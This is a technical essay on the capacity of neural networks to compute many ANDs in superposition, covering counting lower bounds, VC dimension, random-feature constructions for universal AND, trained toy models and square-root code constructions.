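The simple count can fail when a network is allowed permanent errors. If all the functions in a family differ on only one input, a network can answer that input arbitrarily and needs no parameters. The proof therefore uses functions that differ on many inputs. Adler and Shavit call a subfamily β-robust if any two of its functions differ on more than a fraction β of the inputs, and they require β to be at least 2ε.

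Suppose the network is meant to compute g and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Any other function in the subfamily differs from g on more than 2ε of the inputs, so it differs from the network's outputs on more than ε. The function in the subfamily closest to the network's outputs is therefore g, and we can identify it despite the errors. Different functions in the subfamily still need different strings, so the bound becomes log₂ of the subfamily's size. The subfamily is an error-correcting code in which each function is a codeword and its outputs are the symbols.

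Adler and Shavit build the code for the m'! orders greedily, by picking an order, discarding every order too close to it, and repeating. If a = 2εm', each pick discards at most m'!/(m' − a)! orders, so at least (m' − a)! picks are possible. For a million ANDs, this gives 16.5 million bits at an error rate of 5% and 8.7 million at 25%, compared with 18.5 million for a perfect network. Even at 25%, n has to be about 1,050 with 8-bit weights.

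These error rates are measured over the m' inputs that each make one AND true. Adler and Shavit use these inputs because, if the list contains few of the possible pairs, a network that always outputs zeros is right on almost every input with two active features. Such a network could therefore have a very low average error over sparse inputs, and the theorem does not apply to that average.

A similar code exists for unordered lists containing at most half of all pairs. It gives a bound of order m' bits for ε below 1/8, but the constant is small. For a million ANDs, the estimate in the proof is about 180,000 bits, which corresponds to an n of about 150.

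### The classical count, at any precision

All these values of n assume 8-bit weights. Real-valued weights could hold unlimited information, so counting parameter strings would give no bound. But much of that information would have no effect, because small changes in a weight usually don't change a threshold gate's outputs on a finite set of inputs. An older method counts the different outputs instead of the different weights.

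Consider a threshold gate with n inputs, and P points that it should label 0 or 1. Its weights and bias form a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each of the P inputs divides this space by a hyperplane: on one side the gate outputs 1 for that input, and on the other side 0. Together the hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and all weight settings within a region label the P points identically. The number of labelings is therefore at most the number of regions, for which Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, give the standard bound

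2·[C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, n)] ≤ 2(eP/n)ⁿ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. For the four corners of a square, the sum gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. The two missing ones are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and its opposite.

Each weight thus contributes at most about log₂(eP/n) bits, whatever its precision. For a network, we go through the gates from input to output. Given the behaviour of the earlier gates on the P inputs, the next gate again sees P fixed points, so the counts multiply. If every gate has n inputs and the network has W wires in total, then, apart from one bit per gate,

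W·log₂(eP/n) ≥ log₂|F|.

The counting argument is traditionally applied to all Boolean functions of N variables. There are 2^N inputs and 2^(2^N) functions, and each wire contributes at most about N bits, so some functions need roughly 2^N/N wires. Since s gates have at most about s²/2 wires between them, these functions need at least on the order of √(2^N/N) threshold gates. For N = 20, that is about 52,000 wires and 300 gates. Shannon's bound is also about 52,000, but for gates of fan-in two. The bound on threshold gates has a square root because each gate can have many wires. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) cites Nechiporuk (1964) and Lupanov (1972) for the classical constructions of threshold circuits.

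Baldi and Vershynin's bound on labelings holds for any finite set of inputs, so we can also apply it to sparse ones. The application to superposition is our own derivation. Let P = m', with one input for each pair as in Adler and Shavit's proof, and suppose that the codes for the inputs and outputs are the same for every instance. For one layer of n threshold gates with n inputs each, the condition is

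n²·log₂(em'/n) ≥ log₂(m'!), again apart from one bit per gate.

Both logarithms are of order log m', so they cancel up to a constant, and n must be at least of order √m'. For a million ANDs, the condition requires n to be at least about 1,295 at any precision. Counting parameter strings gives 1,520 for 8-bit weights, 1,075 for 16-bit weights and 760 for 32-bit weights, so the classical count gives the stronger bound for weights of 12 bits or more. Allowing unlimited precision weakens Adler and Shavit's bound only by a factor of √(log m'). For ReLU networks of fixed depth, a similar count changes the result by at most logarithmic factors.

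This lower bound depends on the small number of sparse inputs. On all 2ⁿ Boolean inputs, a single gate can compute about 2^(n²) functions, and a layer of n gates can compute about 2^(n³). The exact number for one gate is still unknown, as *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) points out. If we used this larger capacity in place of the count on m' inputs, we would get only n³ ≥ 18.5 million, or n of at least about 265. A gate with 1,000 inputs can use about 1,000 bits per weight on the full set of inputs, but at most 11.4 on a million inputs. Sparsity makes superposition possible, but it also makes the lower bound much stronger because there are fewer inputs on which small differences in the weights can change the output.

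### VC dimension

The count of labelings is closely related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a network's expressive power. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the network can produce every possible 0/1 labeling as its weights vary. Maass credits Cover's 1964 thesis with the first proof that a threshold network with W weights has VC dimension at most of order W log W. Since the VC dimension of a single gate is about equal to its number of weights, many people conjectured that the logarithm was unnecessary.

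Maass disproved the conjecture with a construction that uses permutations and sparse inputs. The input has two blocks of n bits, each with one active bit, at positions p and q. For each q, the network applies a different permutation to p. The weight from bit q to output i stores the position that permutation q sends to i, and two threshold gates for output i test whether that position equals p. The n² weights can encode any list of n permutations. For n = 1,000, there are (1,000!)^1,000 such lists, so specifying one takes 8.5 million bits. Each of the million weights is a number from 1 to 1,000, which takes 10 bits, so the network uses 85% of the weights' capacity.

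Adler and Shavit counted the same kind of family thirty years later, also on inputs with only two active bits. Maass's network does not compute in superposition, because each output has its own gates. Maass showed how much information a network can use, while Adler and Shavit showed how much it needs.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves bounds for piecewise-linear networks, which include ReLU networks. The largest VC dimension attainable with W parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W. Adler and Shavit distinguish their method from such results, which require assumptions about activation functions and network structure. They also argue that lower bounds for memorizing arbitrary examples do not apply directly to 2-AND, because 2-AND cannot represent an arbitrary relationship between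 inputs and outputs.

Adding one gate connects the two, at least for Adler and Shavit's own networks. This derivation is also ours. In these networks, the output vector contains ones if some AND is true and is zero otherwise, so a gate that sums the outputs can detect whether the active pair is on the list. Choose any m' pairs as test inputs, where m' is at most half of all pairs, and label them 0 or 1 arbitrarily. Put the pairs labeled 1 on the list and fill the rest of it with pairs outside the test set. The network with its extra gate then produces the chosen labeling, so its VC dimension is at least m'. The 2017 bound implies that WL·log W is at least of order m', so for fixed depth, n is at least of order √(m'/log m').

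Older theorems therefore already implied a near-quadratic limit on the number of ANDs for threshold and ReLU networks of fixed depth. Adler and Shavit stated the superposition problem precisely enough for such a limit to follow, and gave a short proof that covers any architecture. Their bound, measured in bits, is also larger than the one from VC dimension by a logarithmic factor.

### Memorization and hidden bits

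The role of precision is clearest in memorization, where a network must reproduce Q arbitrary examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that about √Q parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the points are not too close together. VC-dimension bounds show that this is optimal, because a network with W parameters has at most about W layers, so the bound of WL·log W is at most about W² log W. For networks with at most L layers, their construction uses about Q/L parameters.

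A network can store a million binary labels in a thousand weights only if each weight holds about a thousand bits. There are 2^Q ways to label Q examples, so the parameters need Q bits in total, however few parameters there are. Vardi and colleagues prove that such high precision is both necessary and sufficient whenever the number of parameters grows more slowly than the number of examples.

A network can also compute ANDs by memorizing the correct output for every input with two active features, but this is usually a poor method. With a million input features, the network would have to store 5 × 10¹¹ examples, even if the list of ANDs to compute contains only a million pairs and takes about 39 million bits to write down in order. Adler and Shavit conclude that memorization is substantially worse than their own construction. Memorization takes many more bits than the list when the list is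 short, but the difference mostly disappears when the list contains a constant fraction of all pairs, since a table with one entry per pair is then about as compact as the list.

A parameter count can also understate the number of bits, because some threshold gates need high-precision weights. Kılıç gives the example of comparing two N-bit integers, which one gate can do with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on for the bits. Two-layer circuits can compute every threshold function of n inputs with weights of only order log n bits, but they need polynomially many additional gates. Bits are therefore the safer unit for comparing the superposition results with older ones.

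### Wiring, not logic

Adler and Shavit prove the same lower bound for a problem without any logic. In Neural Permutation, the network receives m features and must output them in a specified order, which can be any of the m! possible orders. For a million features, this again takes 18.5 million bits. Replacing the ANDs in 2-AND with ORs or XORs would not change the count, because every argument so far depends only on the number of different functions in the family.

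The bound therefore measures the length of the wiring description. Specifying which inputs each output belongs to takes about log₂ m' bits per output. When the wiring follows a rule, the description can be very short. For example, there are only a million ways to shift a million features cyclically, so the counting bound for a network that must perform an arbitrary one is 20 bits. The network may need many more neurons than this bound implies, but the cause would have to be interference or limited readout, which the count does not include.

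This also explains why the proof needs almost no assumptions. It doesn't involve interference, and it uses sparsity only to choose the test inputs. Any device that can follow an arbitrary list of a million pairs, including an ordinary computer program with a lookup table, needs as much memory for the list as the network does. For networks, the theorem also converts this memory into a number of neurons, and the conversion depends entirely on the square matrices and the number of bits per weight. Spreading the same number of bits over more layers would lower the width. Adler and Shavit also give a construction within a factor of about √(log m') of their lower bound on n, so interference does not force networks to be much wider than the count requires, at least when few features are active.

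### One trained network

A trained language model computes one function, and the counting bound for a family of one function is zero. Adler and Shavit say that the theorem gives no lower bound for any particular function, only for most members of a large family that a single architecture must handle. Shi and colleagues therefore list the result as a limit on realizing a family of functions, separate from six other quantities that researchers call capacity.

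Adler and Shavit reply that the bound applies to the architecture before training, when the same network could still be trained to compute many different functions. They sketch how one might prove this for language models. One would shuffle a training corpus of r words in many different ways and train the same architecture on each version. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to functions that differ on enough inputs, the method with error-correcting codes would give a lower bound of order r log r bits. They leave the proof to future work.

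This proposal has two problems. First, swapping two occurrences of the same word leaves the corpus unchanged, so there are far fewer than r! different shuffles. With a vocabulary of V words there are at most V^r corpora of length r, so the bound can be at most r·log₂V. For a trillion words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 16 trillion bits, or a trillion 16-bit parameters. Second, the premise that different shuffles produce different functions may be false. All shuffles of a corpus have the same word frequencies, so a model that learned only those frequencies would compute nearly the same function after each training run. The functions would differ substantially only if the model memorized the order of the words, which is the ability the bound is supposed to measure.

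The reply is more convincing as a statement about what training might have to store. Adler and Shavit cite Templeton and colleagues, who found roughly twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude higher. Suppose a single layer computed a hundred times as many features, 1.2 billion, from wiring with no pattern. By the ordered count, its parameters would need 34 billion bits, or 4.3 billion 8-bit weights, and a single square matrix holding them would be about 66,000 wide. Limits of this size could matter in practice, but nobody knows how irregular a trained model's wiring is, and regular wiring would need far fewer bits.

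### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Adler and Shavit conclude in their abstract that the bound implies an explicit limit on how far one can sparsify or distill a model while preserving its "expressibility". This follows if "expressibility" means the ability to compute every function in the family by changing the parameters. But someone who compresses a trained model usually wants to preserve only the function it already computes, and the theorem gives no limit for that.

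A compression method that has to work on every instance of 2-AND can compress the weights only so far. Quantization, which reduces the number of bits per weight, is the simplest case. A square matrix with n = 2,000 has four million weights. At 5 bits each, they hold 20 million bits, which is enough for the 18.5 million that a million ANDs in arbitrary order require. At 4 bits each, they hold only 16 million, so they cannot encode every order. For n = 5,000, the bound would allow less than one bit per weight.

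Pruning, which deletes weights, can leave fewer than the 2.3 million weights that the bound seems to require at 8 bits, because the positions of the remaining weights also carry information. In a matrix with n = 5,000, the choice of 1.4 million positions out of 25 million can encode 7.8 million bits. Together with the 11.2 million bits for the values, this is enough to meet the bound. The theorem limits the total length of the description, including the positions, which is a weaker restriction than a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

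In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The count applies if the same small architecture must be able to imitate every network in the family. A small network might imitate one particular teacher with far fewer bits, because the teacher's wiring is regular or many of its features barely affect its outputs. A limit for that case would require evidence about the trained teacher, such as how many features its outputs depend on and how irregularly it combines them.

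The same problem affects Adler and Shavit's conclusion that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. Their results support it for arbitrary lists of ANDs, where the upper and lower bounds nearly meet. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably bound the number of features in a single trained network, because a large network may compute few features, and a network with regular wiring may compute more than the bound for arbitrary lists allows.

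## Universal approximation and layers of random gates

The counting bound for universal AND is zero because its list always contains every pair. If a layer needs many neurons for this task, the reason must be interference. The universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about neural networks, does not specify how many neurons are needed. Later quantitative results in the same theory do, and they explain much of what Hänni and colleagues proved about universal AND in 2024.

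### A theorem without a number

In 1989 Cybenko proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on the cube [0, 1]ᵐ. The hidden units apply a sigmoidal function σ, which goes from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right, and the output is a weighted sum of n units:

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ).

For every continuous function f and every ε > 0, we can choose n and the weights so that this sum stays within ε of f on the whole cube. Hornik, at first with Stinchcombe and White, extended the result to many other activation functions. It also holds for ReLUs, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is sigmoidal.

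Neither the theorem nor its proof bounds n. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem some nonzero signed measure would exist against which every hidden unit integrates to zero. Cybenko shows that no such measure exists. This contradiction proves that an approximating network exists but does not show how to construct one.

For Boolean features the theorem is almost empty, because a lookup table is already exact. For any set A of features, the neuron

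ReLU(sum of the features in A − sum of all other features − |A| + 1)

outputs 1 if the active features are exactly those in A, and 0 otherwise. An output is then the sum of the neurons for the inputs on which it should be 1. Any number of outputs can share the table, so one neuron per admissible input is enough for all Boolean functions at once. With 1,000 features and at most two active, that is 500,501 neurons, about as many as the 499,500 that compute every AND directly. Capacity is about whether fewer will do.

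### Averaging random units

A lemma due to Maurey, which Pisier published in 1981, bounds how many functions are needed to approximate a weighted average of many. Suppose f is a weighted average of functions whose size is at most B. If we draw n of these functions at random, with the weights as probabilities, and take their plain average, the expected squared error is at most B²/n because independent errors partly cancel. At least one possible draw has a squared error no larger than this expected value, so the plain average of some n of the functions approximates f with an error of at most B/√n.

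Barron showed in 1993 that a broad class of functions, defined by a condition on their Fourier transforms, are averages of this kind over sigmoidal units. The error falls like 1/√n regardless of the number of inputs, and the difficulty of a particular function enters only through B.

Barron chooses the hidden units to suit the target function, which doesn't help with a single AND because one ReLU computes it exactly. Universal AND has m(m − 1)/2 targets that must all share the same neurons, so Rahimi and Recht's 2008 work on random features fits it better. They draw the hidden units once, from a distribution that does not depend on the target, and fit only the readout weights.

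A version for Boolean features takes a few lines. Let φ(w, x) be the output of a neuron with random weights w, and suppose each target can be written as

g(x) = E[α(w)·φ(w, x)],

where the coefficient α(w) depends only on the neuron's weights and the product α·φ is never larger than C in absolute value. Averaging this product over n independent neurons gives a linear readout of g. By Hoeffding's inequality, the readout misses by more than ε on a given input with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/(2C²)). Adding up these probabilities over T targets and P inputs (a union bound) shows that

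n ≥ (2C²/ε²)·ln(2TP/δ)

neurons are enough for every target on every input, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of targets appears only inside the logarithm.

### Universal AND from random subsets

Hänni and colleagues give each neuron a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability p. Features in the subset get weight 1, all others get weight 0, and the bias is −1. A neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are active. The readout for the AND of features i and j is the average output of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

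With k active features in total, there are three cases:

| Active members of the pair | Output of a neuron that reads both | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 + the number of other active features it reads | 1 + (k − 2)p |
| one | the number of other active features it reads | (k − 1)p |
| neither | that number minus one, or 0 | at most k²p²/2 |

The reading is never too low, and any excess is interference from other active features that happen to be in the same subsets. A small p limits this interference, but if p is too small, some pairs share no neuron and their AND can't be read. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√n, so that each pair shares about log⁴m neurons. For fixed k and large m, the error is then at most of order log⁴m/√n, and a width of order log⁸m/ε² brings it below ε.

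This width is polylogarithmic: it grows like a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows like m². The saving is less impressive at realistic sizes. If we take the formula's unstated constant to be 1, use natural logarithms and set ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.3 × 10¹¹ neurons for a million features, about a quarter of the 5 × 10¹¹ in the direct solution. Below roughly 390,000 features, it gives more neurons than the direct solution.

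Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had published the construction earlier that year in a forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. A commenter pointed out that with 100 features and 100 neurons, the formula for the probability p gives 2.12, which exceeds 1. The authors replied that they had designed the construction for its behaviour in the limit and had not tuned it for any finite size.

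Tuning makes a large difference. If at most two features are active, the reading is exactly 1 when the AND is true. When the AND is false, the reading stays below 0.1 as long as no third feature appears in more than a tenth of the neurons that a pair shares. For a million features and p = 0.043, a Chernoff bound over all m³/2 combinations of a pair and a third feature shows that about 855,000 neurons are enough to meet this condition with 99% probability. Each pair then shares about 1,600 neurons.

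No weight or output in this construction is negative, so the interference is always positive and averaging over more neurons does not cancel it. The error of about (k − 1)p falls only when p does, and p can fall no faster than about 1/√n if every pair must share some neurons. The error rate therefore resembles Maurey's but has a different cause. In the tuned version, the width grows like 1/ε³, because each pair must also share enough neurons with a third feature to make that overlap predictable. The theorem's 1/ε² is still correct for fixed ε and large m, where the eighth power of the logarithm covers the extra factor of 1/ε.

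### Random weights of both signs

Hänni and colleagues also prove that an ordinary random layer works, with Gaussian weights and no bias. The idea is easiest to see if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, which is also where their proof starts. Take weights of +1 or −1 with equal probability. A neuron then outputs

(Σ wₐxₐ)² = (number of active features) + 2·(sum of wₐw_b over all pairs of active features).

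Multiplying the output by wᵢwⱼ and averaging over the random signs eliminates every term except the one for the pair i, j, which gives 2 if both are active. Half of this average is therefore the AND, with no systematic error.

By the same formula, the layer's activation vector is, apart from the count of active features, a sum of directions, one for each true AND. The direction for the pair i, j has entries proportional to wᵢwⱼ. These directions are almost orthogonal, with typical overlaps of 1/√n. The squaring produces all the products at once, and the random weights store them in superposition. The polylogarithmic width therefore follows from the usual exponential storage capacity, applied to m²/2 features instead of m.

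With ReLUs, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If feature i is inactive, the sign of its weight doesn't affect a neuron's output, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both features are active, two weights of the same sign push a neuron's input further from zero than two weights of opposite signs. Since a ReLU keeps positive values and discards negative ones, the neurons with matching signs have a higher average output.

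This signal is weaker than with squares. For weights of ±1, let Z be the contribution of the other active features. Averaging over the signs of wᵢ and wⱼ leaves

¼·[ReLU(Z + 2) − 2ReLU(Z) + ReLU(Z − 2)],

which is zero whenever |Z| ≥ 2. Only neurons near the bend of the ReLU carry information about the AND. With k active features, Z has a typical size of √k, so about one neuron in √k carries the signal, while the outputs that act as noise also have size √k. After rescaling the signal to 1, the error is of order k/√n.

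The signal's strength also depends on how many other features are active. It is 1/2 when no others are active and 1/4 when one is, so a readout scaled for two active features gives 0.5 instead of 1 when there is a third. The full proof by Hänni and colleagues assumes that all inputs produce vectors of nearly equal length. They remove this assumption by adding two layers that equalize the lengths, so the network has three layers instead of one.

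This problem does not arise with at most two active features. By a Chernoff bound like the one above, about 47,000 random-sign neurons are enough to read off every AND of a million features to within 0.1, with probability 99%. That is 18 times fewer than with random subsets, because positive and negative interference cancel. Neither figure comes from Hänni and colleagues, who give only asymptotic widths.

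### What training finds

Training may not find good weights even when they exist. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni trained small networks on universal AND, then reset the first layer to random values and trained only the readout. With 100 features and 100 neurons, the errors were comparably small with the trained and the random first layer. They called this weak evidence, because they had no clear standard for a small error. They also note that (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, a readout that uses no neurons, is within 1/4 of the AND, so an ε of 1/4 or more is not evidence that a layer has computed the AND.

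*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studied the trained solution in more detail. The network has a single ReLU layer and a trained linear readout for all pairs. The standard setting has 1,000 neurons and 100 input features, exactly three of which are active. To keep the network from outputting only zeros, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active members contributed equally. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

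In the trained networks, every neuron received input from every feature, rather than from a random subset, and contributed to every AND. Each neuron's weights had one of two values, one positive and one negative, which seemed to be assigned to the features at random. Representative values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, so the average weight is close to zero.

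For a given pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes: A has two positive weights, C has two negative ones, and B₁ and B₂ have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their outputs are:

| Active features | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
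| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column adds the classes with matching signs and subtracts the others. The theorem about random layers uses the same rule, and the trained readout is close to it. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the loss was worse by just a constant factor. Newgas doubts that the clean two-valued pattern would appear outside toy models.

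Newgas estimates the variance of a reading at order k²/n, which agrees with the error of k/√n above. For random subsets the estimate is k/(√n·log²m), so the dense solution should have lower variance when k is small compared with √n/log²m. Newgas says the derivation is not rigorous. It treats the effect of the ReLU on the variance as a constant factor and leaves out the systematic positive interference of the subset construction. Including that interference would favour the dense solution further. But this comparison cannot explain the experiment, because with 100 features and 1,000 neurons the formula for p gives 0.67, so the subsets would contain about two thirds of the features and would not be sparse.

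Weight decay probably matters as well, since it favours spreading a computation over many small weights. Accuracy alone cannot explain the dense solution, because the networks kept it even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron and make no errors. With ten or more active features, training often failed to find the circuit, especially when there were no more neurons than features. Some networks learned only a multiple of the sum of the two features, and others left the first layer at its initial values and relied on the readout.

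### How much of this is old

Universal AND with random weights is close to random-feature approximation plus a union bound. The first layer is random, the readout is linear, the error falls like 1/√n, and the number of neurons required grows only logarithmically with the number of targets. A random layer is therefore efficient only for computing many ANDs. In the example with a million features, the same argument requires about 26,000 neurons for a single AND and 47,000 for all 5 × 10¹¹.

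However, the generic theorem does not give the value of C, which is needed to bound the width. For ANDs on k-sparse inputs, the product α·φ has a typical size of order k, independent of m, which gives a width of order k²/ε² before logarithms. If all inputs were admissible, k could be as large as m, and the width would be at least of order m², no better than one neuron per pair. The saving comes entirely from the small norm of an AND on sparse inputs. Most of Hänni and colleagues' argument is devoted to proving this for ReLUs. They also give the readouts explicitly, whereas users of random features normally fit them to data.

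Hänni and colleagues describe their results as "similar in flavor" to those of Rahimi and Recht, but note that the older work has fewer true features than dimensions. This difference changes the purpose of the theorem but hardly affects the proof, since the union bound works the same way whether T is smaller or larger than n. The random-subset version is further from the older theory, because its readings have a systematic error that shrinks with p. It is also the weaker of the two constructions, at least when few features are active.

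Because a random layer can compute the AND of two features, a linear probe (a readout fitted to a network's activations) can find that AND even if the network never uses it, which complicates interpretability. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why Marks could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features from language models. Newgas's four classes allow any function of two features to be read, including XOR, but reading XOR takes larger weights than reading a single feature. Regularization should therefore make a probe read the single feature when both fit the data.

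### Why the width can be below the counting bound

Adler and Shavit's counting bound implies that a network with one square matrix of 8-bit weights needs about 1.5 million neurons to compute arbitrary ordered lists of 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs. That is over thirty times the 47,000 random neurons that are enough for universal AND. The results do not conflict, because universal AND is a single fixed function.

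The width does not include the m²/2 readout vectors. Each has n coefficients, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁶ numbers in the example. The network does not have to store these numbers, since each is a product of two first-layer signs. But if a narrow next layer has to use a particular list of ANDs, its weights must encode which readouts to use, and the counting bound applies again.

In the discussion of the forum post, a self-described "vocal critic of the whole concept of superposition" wrote that it "has changed my mind a lot". Earlier work had shown only how to store and retrieve many sparse variables, and the critic thought a smaller number of ordinary summary variables could describe these just as well. The post gave a definition that did not depend on what humans find interpretable, and the beginnings of a method for general computation on more variables than dimensions.

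Universal AND only partly supports the second point, because with squared activations it amounts to storing products along random directions. General computation requires a later layer to use those products as inputs while still in superposition. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the errors would then behave like independent noise. ReLU outputs are never negative, so ANDs that share a feature tend to have directions with positive overlap, and their interference can add up instead of cancelling.

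## Square-root constructions, old and new

A deep network benefits from ANDs computed in superposition only if the next layer can use them without unpacking them into one neuron each. Adler and Shavit give a construction that meets this condition, with inputs, outputs and intermediate vectors that all fit into about √m' log m' neurons. This is close to their counting lower bound of √(m' log m'). Circuit theorists found a similar square-root reduction in the 1960s and 1970s when they replaced gates of fan-in two with threshold gates that take many inputs.

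### Short random codes

In this construction, each feature's code is a random set of neurons. Each neuron is in the code with probability p, so the code has about r = pn neurons, and p is chosen to make r proportional to log m. An active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its code. To read a feature, we average the activation vector over its code.

An active feature then reads as 1, plus any interference. An inactive feature reads as the number of neurons its code shares with the codes of active features, divided by r. Two codes share r²/n neurons on average. With r = 64 and n = 750,000, more than 99% of pairs share no neuron, and most of the rest share just one, which gives a reading of 1/64. The random directions of earlier sections instead interfere by about 1/√n nearly every time.

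Neural Permutation, the problem of putting m features into a prescribed order, is the simplest use of these codes. The layer sends feature i to position j by connecting every neuron in the code of i to every neuron in the new code of j, with weight 1/r. If i is active, each neuron in the new code receives r contributions of 1/r, which add up to 1. In matrix form the layer is CPD, where D reads all m features, P permutes them and C writes them back as codes. The network never computes the vector of m readings, because the three matrices are multiplied into one n × n matrix before it runs.

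The noise comes from inactive features with nonzero readings. A neuron belongs to about mr/n codes, and each active feature adds r/n on average to the reading of each of those features. With k active features, the neuron receives about kmr²/n² of unwanted input. If n is a large enough multiple of √m·r, this stays below 1/4, and two layers of ReLUs can remove it. They compute y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), which maps values up to 1/4 to 0 and values of 3/4 or more to 1. Since r is proportional to log m, the width is of order √m log m.

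Adler and Shavit describe this noise as precisely the obstruction to a width below √(m log m), which seems too strong. The noise explains why this particular layer needs √m log m neurons, but the counting bound would hold without any noise.

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described an associative memory in 1969 whose weight matrix links the neurons of one short code to those of another in the same way as the permutation layer, but with weights of only 0 and 1. With codes of about log n neurons, this memory stores on the order of n²/log² n pairs, the same capacity as the permutation layer.

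### One AND, step by step

For ANDs, suppose first that every input feature belongs to only one AND and that at most two features are active. Each AND gets a random code of its own, and the network goes through five steps:

1. Read every input feature from the compressed vector.
2. On each neuron in an AND's code, add the readings of its two inputs, with a bias of −1.
3. Apply a ReLU and the threshold described above.
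4. For each AND, average the result over its code.
5. Write these averages back as a sum of fresh codes, and apply the threshold again.

The first two steps combine into one n × n matrix, and the averaging and rewriting combine into another. The network never applies a ReLU to the unpacked readings, since that would require one neuron per feature.

Let δ be the total noise that reaches a neuron in the code of one particular AND. The neuron then goes through the following values, apart from chance overlaps between the codes of different ANDs:

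| Active inputs of the AND | Sum with bias | After the threshold | Average over the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 + δ | 1 | 1 |
| one | δ | 0 | 0 |
| neither | −1 + δ | 0 | 0 |

The middle row needs the threshold because a ReLU with a bias of exactly −1 passes δ on unchanged when one input is active, although it removes the noise when neither is.

Chance overlaps between codes add a second kind of noise. If another AND is true, every neuron in its code outputs 1, and a few of those neurons may also belong to the code we are tracing. If the two active features belong to different ANDs, the codes of those ANDs may share a neuron, which then receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 although neither AND is true. The averaging step reduces each stray 1 to 1/r. When the network writes the averages back, a neuron receives stray readings from about m'r/n ANDs, which add up to about m'r²/n² when one AND is true.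 The last threshold removes this noise too, so the output is exactly the sum of the new codes of the true ANDs, and another layer of the same kind can follow without inheriting any error.

A random draw of codes can fail, but the builder can test the network on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if any output is wrong. The finished network is deterministic and correct on all admissible inputs.

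Adler and Shavit give only asymptotic widths, so we estimated the figures below, assuming that the number of chance overlaps is Poisson-distributed and allowing a 1% chance that the draw fails. With a sharper threshold, placed at 1/2, a million single-use ANDs need about 750,000 neurons, compared with a million in the direct solution. With the original threshold, which tolerates noise only up to 1/4, they need about 2.2 million, so superposition saves nothing. The square-root scaling becomes visible at larger sizes. With the sharper threshold, a hundred million ANDs need about 9.2 million neurons, which is only about twelve times the width for a hundred times as many outputs.

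Most of this width protects against rare coincidences. With 750,000 neurons, the average noise in the second step is only about 0.03, but the guarantee covers all 1.5 trillion combinations of an active input and a neuron. If the network only has to be right on 99% of random pairs of active inputs, about 180,000 neurons are enough.

For a million ANDs, the construction uses about 500 times as many neurons as the counting bound of 1,520. The upper and lower bounds therefore determine the exponent but do not give a practical estimate of how many features a layer of a given width can compute.

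### Inputs that appear in many ANDs

An input that appears in t ANDs has to activate the neurons in t codes, about tr neurons in all. Two such inputs share about t²r²/n neurons by chance, and each shared neuron outputs a false 1 when both inputs are active. At t = m'^(1/4), the number of false 1s is of order log m', about the number of neurons in one code. For larger t, the false 1s soon far outnumber the true ones.

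Adler and Shavit define an input's feature influence as the number of outputs it can affect, and they call an input heavy if its influence exceeds m'^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million ANDs. Universal AND on 1,415 features has about a million outputs, and each feature appears in 1,414 of them, so every input is heavy.

An AND of two heavy inputs uses the random subsets of Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, in which an input's code doesn't depend on the ANDs it appears in. If each neuron belongs to a given code with probability m'^(−1/4), any two codes share about log m' neurons, enough to read the AND. This method would fail if all inputs used it, because with up to 2m' inputs, each neuron would collect noise from about 2m'^(3/4) features, for a total of order m'^(1/4). Heavy inputs can use it because there are at most 2m'^(3/4) of them, since each appears in more than m'^(1/4) ANDs and the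 whole list of ANDs has only 2m' input places.

ANDs of one heavy and one light input combine the two methods. The heavy input keeps its own code, and the light input sends its signal to a random part of that code. This fails if thousands of light inputs share one heavy partner, because they all send their signals to the same code. Inputs that appear in more than √m' ANDs are therefore handled in a separate part of the network, with codes that each cover a constant fraction of its neurons. Without a safeguard, two of these inputs active together would turn on so many neurons that false outputs would appear everywhere. One extra neuron detects this case and sends a large negative signal that silences that part of the network, while another part computes the AND of the two. This switch requires at most two active features, and the remedy for k active features multiplies the width by a factor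 exponential in k.

The full construction uses O(√m' log m') neurons and a constant number of layers. The theorems in the body prove this figure, but the abstract gives O(√(m' log m')) neurons, which would match the lower bound exactly. The abstract's parameter count, O(m' log² m'), is consistent with the larger figure because it is the square of √m' log m'.

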